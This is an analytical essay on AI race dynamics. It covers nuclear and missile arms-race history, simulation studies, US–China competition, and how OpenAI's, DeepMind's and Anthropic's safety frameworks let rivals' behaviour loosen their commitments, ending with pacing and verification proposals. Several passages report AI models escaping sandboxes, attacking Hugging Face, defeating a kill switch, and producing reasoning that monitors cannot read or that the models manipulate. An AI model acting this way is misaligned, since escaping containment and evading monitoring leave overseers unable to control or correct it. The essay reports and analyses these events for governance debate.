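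Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. The project had started because people believed Germany might build one first, but by then it no longer depended on that belief, and hardly anyone followed him. He wrote in 1985 that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers.

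Secrecy had meanwhile alerted the Soviet Union. In early 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing papers on fission. He correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Joseph Stalin, urging him to build one too. Soviet spies supplied much better evidence. The race with Germany that the Americans feared never took place, but their attempt to win it helped start one with the Soviet Union.

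The Americans made a similar mistake about missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence officials warned that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, intelligence officials had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

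The United States kept building, and the Soviet Union was now far behind. In 1962 the Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which nearly led to nuclear war. The United States had 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles by 1967, and the Soviet Union had more than a thousand long-range missiles by about 1970. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who oversaw much of the American buildup, admitted in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

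Both fears were reasonable. A Nazi atomic bomb could have been much worse than an unnecessary race, so even a small chance that Germany would build one first justified a large effort. The Soviet Union might also have built its bombs and missiles whatever the Americans did. But American leaders committed to enormous programs before they had good evidence about their rivals, and the programs continued after the evidence arrived. An AI race started as a precaution would probably be just as hard to stop.

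### Races in games and laboratories

Some researchers study how a race to superintelligence might unfold by asking people to act one out. In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, teams represent the US and Chinese governments and large AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, most of them with 8 to 12 players.

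Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions it invents and divides its research effort between making AI more capable, applying it and making it safe. Each team commits to its choices without knowing the others' choices, and can keep some of its own secret. The teams work towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team builds such a system, a facilitator usually rolls dice to decide whether the system is safe.

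The technology companies almost always ended up racing when their research was public. They told governments that safety was important but often gave it low priority internally. Teams also deceived one another. For example, a company might sign a treaty not to advance AI until the safety work was done, then continue in secret. Several teams often finished on the last turn, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome for everyone. The losing side sometimes used military force to stop the winning one. Good endings almost always required coordination, and were most likely when teams recognized the danger early, built trust over several years and agreed on strict verification.

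The design of the game explains some of these results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote the rules so that companies would outpace governments that did nothing, and the facilitators decided the outcomes of the players' actions. The study relies on the memories of three facilitators, who had also helped design the game and write the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many of the players worked on AI or were training to, and may have acted out a story they already knew. The games show how a race could develop, and how easily agreements might fail, but not how likely either is.

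*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a more controlled test, in which paid volunteers played online in pairs. Each player was a company that chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved it forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of ending it. The company that had gone furthest won a prize, but it could also lose everything it had earned. That risk rose with how often it had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

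Data from the 338 players Fernández Domingos and Han analyzed did not support the main predictions they had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and players who liked risk were no more reckless than others.

When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. When the two were level and a player had just chosen safely, the odds of that player choosing unsafely next were 80–90% higher if the opponent had just made an unsafe choice. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices. Players who were ahead chose more safely in some conditions, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.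 The researchers caution that all these associations may not be causal.

The experiment fits the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness, but it doesn't test the trust dilemma. Before any setback, players earned 2 points each per round if both chose unsafe development and 1 point each if both chose safe development. Players therefore had reason to be reckless even if they trusted each other. Unsafe development also endangered only the player who chose it, while a superintelligence that escaped control would harm everyone.

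### Whether the United States and China are racing

A country can develop AI quickly without racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country is racing to AGI if its main aim in frontier AI is to reach AGI before others. By that standard, American politicians often talk as if they were in a race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's remark, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

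American companies have encouraged this belief. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report the article cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Companies have since cited the race when asking for military contracts, fewer regulations and permission to train AI on copyrighted work.

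Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, found in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that neither public statements nor what outsiders know about China's investments showed that it was racing to AGI. He concluded that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts China's focus on long-term development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

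Chinese policy documents mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Transformer's article, whose author has worked with him, notes that China's main AI plan, AI+, is about using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a national superintelligence project would probably require.

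The American government isn't consistently racing either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and now allows Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world would be unlikely to sell its main rival the means to build it. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also noted that researchers still moved between countries and that companies were giving away many advanced models. The two wouldn't expect either of these things in a real race.

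The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), however, sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The best evidence for the second is what Chinese companies are doing. The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year in 2026 were within a few percent of the leading American ones.

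President Xi Jinping also told officials in April 2025 to "secure a competitive edge in AI", although he didn't name the United States (Wong, 2025, *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative*). Public documents can't rule out a secret Chinese superintelligence program. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program, and outsiders might mistake the data centers of a superintelligence project for ordinary commercial ones.

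The evidence best supports the view that American companies are racing one another, while several Chinese companies follow as fast as their chip supply allows. Neither government seems to have made superintelligence the main aim of its AI policy. This should make American officials more confident that China would hold back if the United States did, but it doesn't prove that China would, because it could still decide to race later.

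A country could also build superintelligence without racing to do so. An essay published by the Lowy Institute describes Chinese developers as doggedly in pursuit and argues that they could probably follow closely if an American company succeeded. If the American companies stopped, the Chinese ones might catch up and continue. But they would probably slow down too, because they learn from the leaders' published methods and can train their own models on the leaders' output. An American pause would therefore gain some time even without an agreement with China, but nobody knows how much.

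The belief in a race is already affecting the United States and China. In 2022 the United States imposed broad controls on chip exports, partly to secure a lead in AGI, according to The Wire China. China has since put even more emphasis on making its own chips, which Americans can take as a sign that it is racing. The Trump administration opened its July 2025 AI plan by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant in a meeting at an AI conference in Shanghai at the time said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

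## How rivals' behaviour entered company safety rules

An AI company that expects a race has to decide what it will do if a rival behaves recklessly. The leading companies' written answers have changed. In 2018 OpenAI promised to help a careful rival finish first. By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had rules under which they could accept more risk because a rival was careless.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

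In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

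OpenAI argued in the same document that it had to be at the cutting edge to have influence, because policy work and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient". But it accepted that it could fulfil its mission by helping somebody else build AGI. Developers rarely concede that someone else might be better suited to build it. The promise could make a race safer if rivals believed it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that doesn't mind losing has no reason to skimp on precautions.

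In early 2023 OpenAI cited the promise and its cap on investors' profits, which it dropped in 2025, as two of the ways it had arranged its incentives to favor a good outcome. Altman left the promise out of the principles he published in April 2026 and didn't mention the Charter. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI would then resume its own work, whereas under the Charter it would give up its attempt and help the other project.

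The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the promise formally stands. But rivals would be unwise to rely on it, because OpenAI alone would judge whether another company shared its values and was closer to AGI, and its investors would have good reason to object if it stopped competing.

### What the safety frameworks allow

Most frontier AI companies publish a safety framework, a voluntary document that lists dangerous capabilities and the protections each one requires. OpenAI (2023) called its first one the Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the current version, which has two thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm more dangerous, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could create new ways of causing severe harm, so it also needs safeguards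 during development.

The 2025 revision also added a clause about rivals. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to do four things:

- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed
- announce the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
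- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI reasons that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous, so its own safeguards could no longer reduce the risk as much. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders make the final decision on safeguards after hearing from an internal advisory group, and a board committee oversees them.

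In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company said in August it would revise the framework. OpenAI was still applying the same thresholds in September. It has also promised to slow or stop a system it can't sufficiently safeguard when going ahead "would pose an unacceptable safety risk". That promise doesn't mention rivals, but what OpenAI considers unacceptable could still depend on what they have released.

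Google DeepMind (2025) is vaguer. It warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In version 3.0, from September 2025, it called safety "a global public good", according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, and argued that protections work best when the whole industry adopts them. In July 2026, ConductAtlas found the same point about security measures in the framework. The argument has some merit, because guarding one model against thieves achieves little if they can steal an equally capable one elsewhere. But outsiders can't easily tell when Google would use it as a reason to do less. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the latest version, from April 2026, as an improvement that still relies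 on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the strongest promise and changed it the most. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set safety levels for increasingly dangerous models. Anthropic said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outran its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research group GovAI also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

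Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped that commitment. The version that took effect in July 2026 gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. Anthropic writes that its previous policy would have reduced the risk from its own models to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". But the total risk depends on every developer, so the policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

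The old promise was less absolute than that description suggests, and the 2026 rewrite made an existing exception the general rule. A footnote in the October 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is widest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI make a strong argument both that well-funded attackers are unlikely to steal it and that even the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it. Anthropic promises to do ambitious security research, keep full records of its AI development and test its models' behavior, but it does not promise that these measures will be enough. Whatever its rivals do, it promises to keep at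 least its present protections against people using its models to make known biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic also has a procedure for going ahead when the risk from the industry as a whole is high. It can argue that its own systems add relatively little risk, an argument it calls marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve risk reports. In these cases, the reports also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company.

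An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The last row of this table follows from what the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
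| A rival has a better protection that Anthropic could afford to copy | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A careless rival is close behind, or Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are | No promise to delay |

Anthropic therefore promises to wait when it is far ahead or when everyone else is careful, but not in a close race with a reckless competitor, which is the situation people fear most. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic revised the text in April 2026 to clarify that it is free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which is much weaker than a requirement to pause.

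Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models that pass a high threshold. A model passes if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, or if Anthropic expects that it will. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Whether it now has to delay anything depends largely on what it knows about its rivals.

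### How the bar moves

Suppose that when every company has strong safeguards, the chance that somebody uses AI to cause a biological catastrophe is 0.1% a year. Then one company releases a powerful model with almost no safeguards, and the chance rises to 2%. A second company has an equally powerful model. Before its rival's release, selling that model with weak safeguards would have added almost two percentage points to the risk. Now it would add only 0.2, because most people who want to make a weapon can already use the rival's model. The second company decides that 0.2 points is small, announces that it is adjusting its requirements and releases the model.

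If three more companies do the same, the risk reaches 2.8%. Each can truthfully say it made little difference, but the four companies that followed the first have together added 0.8 percentage points, eight times the original risk.

This may also be very hard to reverse. If a government shuts down the original reckless model, attackers can switch to any of the other four, so the risk barely falls. Each of the four companies can then argue that withdrawing its own model would achieve almost nothing, which is the replacement argument written into company policy. By Parfit's reasoning, the companies are responsible as a group, because they could remove the danger if they all withdrew their models.

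OpenAI's conditions would limit the damage, but perhaps not by much. Suppose strong safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse and the reckless company's stop 10%. Safeguards that stop 20% would be more protective than the reckless company's, but would let through 80 times as many attempts as the strong ones. The requirement not to meaningfully increase the overall risk offers better protection, provided that OpenAI counts how other companies will respond as well as the effect of its own release.

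These clauses have no effect while every company keeps its safeguards strong. Problems start when one company weakens them, or when others wrongly believe that it has, which is why OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts first is valuable. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as comparing its own risks with those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to avoid those risks, but if its rivals reason in the same way, they will treat the risk from Anthropic's models as unavoidable too.

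### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026 without waiting for its rivals. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), in July OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI added that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

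OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. On September 20, a research model found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up, and escaped a restricted training environment. The kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. During the halt, it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

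OpenAI used the time to find flaws in its new defenses. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company's strongest models attacked those defenses and found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

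Several things made these pauses easier than the one Anthropic no longer promises. Models had already broken out, so the danger was no longer a forecast. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for Critical models during development, and the clause about rivals did not obviously excuse a leak in OpenAI's own laboratory. Staff were worried, and the White House had invited AI executives to a meeting on September 29. OpenAI could also fix much of the problem with engineering and keep selling its existing models in the meantime.

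The pauses were also short. Together they lasted about 25 days, a little over a quarter of a three-month lead, and OpenAI continued some research during both. A company that had to wait two years for an alignment method would lose far more. The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop alone for weeks after a frightening incident, but they provide little evidence about whether it would stop for years because of a danger it could only predict.

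OpenAI's decision to release Astra between the pauses is less encouraging. Marcus (2026), in *Pause OpenAI, now*, complained that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Developers look for signs of bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, and Astra could solve difficult problems without writing much. Marcus quoted Robert Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, who accused OpenAI of sacrificing this check to stay competitive. OpenAI had begun monitoring everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, but a monitor can't read reasoning that the model never writes down. If Wiblin is right, competition weakened an important safeguard without OpenAI invoking its clause.

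### Whether to promise to stop alone

Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. It writes that the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

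If careless rivals were only months behind, a company that stopped alone for three years would probably have no influence left by the end. This is a strong argument against promising to stop for as long as safety requires, but it assumes that the company does more good than harm by staying at the frontier, which is uncertain.

Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to keep it, acknowledging that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Semafor reported that a board member defended the change as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison suits the critics better, because Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing, even if he begged to be untied.

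Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything, and he asks why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic can't. This is a serious problem for a company that hopes to improve its rivals by example. But Anthropic could always change its own policy, and a promise it expected to break under pressure would have misled anyone who relied on it, so admitting this openly was better than leaving the promise in place and ignoring it.

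A company could make a smaller promise that would be easier to keep, such as stopping for a month after any serious loss of control, whatever its rivals were doing. OpenAI has already done almost as much without a promise. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that their own pause had put them at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground. A month would not be enough to solve alignment, but a fixed commitment would let rivals know in advance that at least one competitor would stop when something went badly wrong.

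## Developers who would slow down if others did

Many people at the leading AI companies share Altman and Brockman's worry about falling behind. They think AI is advancing too fast. They won't slow down for long on their own, but say they would under a rule that also bound their rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

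The position makes sense in a trust dilemma, where both sides do best by holding back together. A company acting alone also can't delay the technology by more than its own lead, a limit that doesn't apply to a rule binding everyone. Suppose the company is three months ahead and slows to half speed while its closest rival continues as before. The rival catches up after six months, when the company has made three months of progress instead of six, so the frontier is three months behind where it would have been. If the company slows to a quarter of its speed, the rival catches up after four months, and the delay is again three months.

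The position is also convenient, because a company can keep racing until somebody else makes a rule that slows everyone down. The best evidence that developers mean it is what they do to bring about such a rule, especially when that requires them to give something up.

### The 2023 letter and the 2026 statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. Elon Musk and thousands of others signed, but no leading company paused.

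Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at the time. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said he didn't see how a pause could work without governments. The letter had already proposed a slowdown that would include rival developers, which many developers now say they want, but it had no means of enforcement.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned in a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that once AI automates AI research, progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

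The employees wanted society to have "the option to buy time". They did not ask anyone to slow down, propose a pause, speed limit or deadline, or promise anything on behalf of their companies. This helps explain why Amodei, Pachocki, Jared Kaplan (Anthropic's chief science officer) and the chief scientist of Meta AI could all sign. They could support the request and go on building as before. By September more than 1,300 people had signed, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

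John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. He also wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Common knowledge is valuable in a trust dilemma because each side holds back only if it is confident that the other will. But signers give up very little by signing, so a signature should raise that confidence only slightly.

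### Three warnings in a week

In "An Alien Mind", published on September 6, 2026, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how an AI will apply its values in new situations, so they depend on watching what it does. OpenAI has mainly done this by reading models' written reasoning, but Pachocki said this method was becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

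Pachocki wanted governments and others to turn the companies' voluntary safety frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary. OpenAI paused some training later that month. But Nolan reports that it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28, nine days before the essay.

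In a companion post, OpenAI said that experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. According to Fortune (2026), people still had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours. Pachocki thought the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that defenders would need them against other people's AI.

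Within two days Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff did not understand the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff did but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

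Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with Coxon's warning about extinction while keeping their jobs at Anthropic, though they did not endorse everything he said. Axios reported that Hubinger wrote that the company was "trying its best". Marks said companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He said researchers' methods could only "nudge" AI towards better behavior.

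In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI's capabilities advance without stopping development. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

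Amodei proposed three steps, which could overlap:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

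Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies, but it did not promise to slow down alone. Amodei hoped that coordination could give alignment research "an extra year or two" without developers losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead.

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people well, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about experiments, but people could have used the time to start training evaluators, agreeing on measurements and drafting laws, which he now needs for his plan. He now counts time for public debate as a benefit of pacing.

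In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with it.

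The table shows how the authors of the September warnings treat the four claims.

| Author | Inevitability | Power | Better hands | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Revised: the current path leads to recursive self-improvement, but people can choose how to proceed | Kept | Weakened: no company's methods are good enough for full speed much longer | Kept |
| Coxon | Treats the race as something the companies choose | Kept, with emphasis on the danger | Rejected for OpenAI and Anthropic | Abandoned in practice when he left |
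| Amodei | Kept for whether powerful AI arrives, revised for how fast | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Amodei and Pachocki still believe that being at the frontier gives a company influence, so both still want to be there. They have moved furthest from the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. In 2015 Altman thought humanity almost definitely couldn't stop itself from developing AI, and gave this as a reason to start a company. If a common rule can slow every developer, people have some choice about when superintelligence arrives, and a company has less reason to hurry.

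### A limit that people can measure

A rule needs a limit that inspectors can check. The amount of computation used in training is an obvious candidate, but a fixed limit soon goes out of date as algorithms improve.

In November, Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss instead. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how poorly it predicts. The loss for each piece of text is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Developers average this over a large amount of text. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity, which is 4 for this model, as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. At one in three, the loss falls to 1.10 and the perplexity to 3.

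Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI published its loss history, and Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies rarely share such data, and the exchange gives them something concrete to negotiate over.

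Kaplan warns that a limit based on loss has drawbacks that a complete system would have to make up for. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company that had reached its limit could still use reinforcement learning to make its models more capable. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

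Other measurements relate more directly to what developers fear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures could show whether recursive self-improvement is under way, though a company has some freedom in deciding what counts as research done by AI.

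Testing models directly is becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Evaluators could therefore miss a model crossing a limit when that limit matters most.

### Checking that everyone complies

Embedded evaluators are the most developed part of Amodei's plan. Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

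Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. There is also no settled way to pay them.

The first results came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

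That is a reasonable concern for a company trying to slow the field, but it means that rivals, who most need reassurance, have to rely on METR's judgment. A shared auditor could help. In their 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its work. Others would then pause related work, and everyone would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor would test several companies' models, so each company could trust the result without seeing the others' secrets.

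Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that supervisors can work inside banks because governments require it and can impose large fines. He also expects badly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the company they are evaluating.

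METR's work so far is some evidence against the charge that it will simply please Anthropic. It disclosed the redactions, and in a separate review it said Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI research was accelerating. But an evaluator's criticism can't force a company to stop. Amodei's November proposal would partly answer Karpf by putting embedded evaluators into law.

Inspections don't have to be perfect to discourage cheating. Suppose a limit is worth 10 to a company if everyone obeys it, 12 if the company secretly breaks it, and 4 if the race resumes. If inspectors catch cheating early with probability *d*, and the other companies then resume racing, cheating is worth 12(1 − *d*) + 4*d* on average, or 12 − 8*d*. This is less than 10 whenever *d* is above 25%. The inspectors would have to be far more reliable if a single undetected violation could produce a superintelligence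 that nobody could control. They would also have to work at every frontier company, since evaluators at Anthropic can tell its rivals only about Anthropic.

### Permission to coordinate

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A joint promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement even if its purpose was safety. Amodei says some forms of coordination that would make a difference are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Alaga and Schuett identified the same obstacle three years earlier.

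In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Companies could abuse a broad exemption by using an agreement to release models more slowly to also spend less and charge more. But Congress could set the limit by law, and companies would then not need to make an agreement with each other. Pachocki's common limits might also reduce the legal risk, since each company would adopt them individually, but nobody could force a company to keep its promise.

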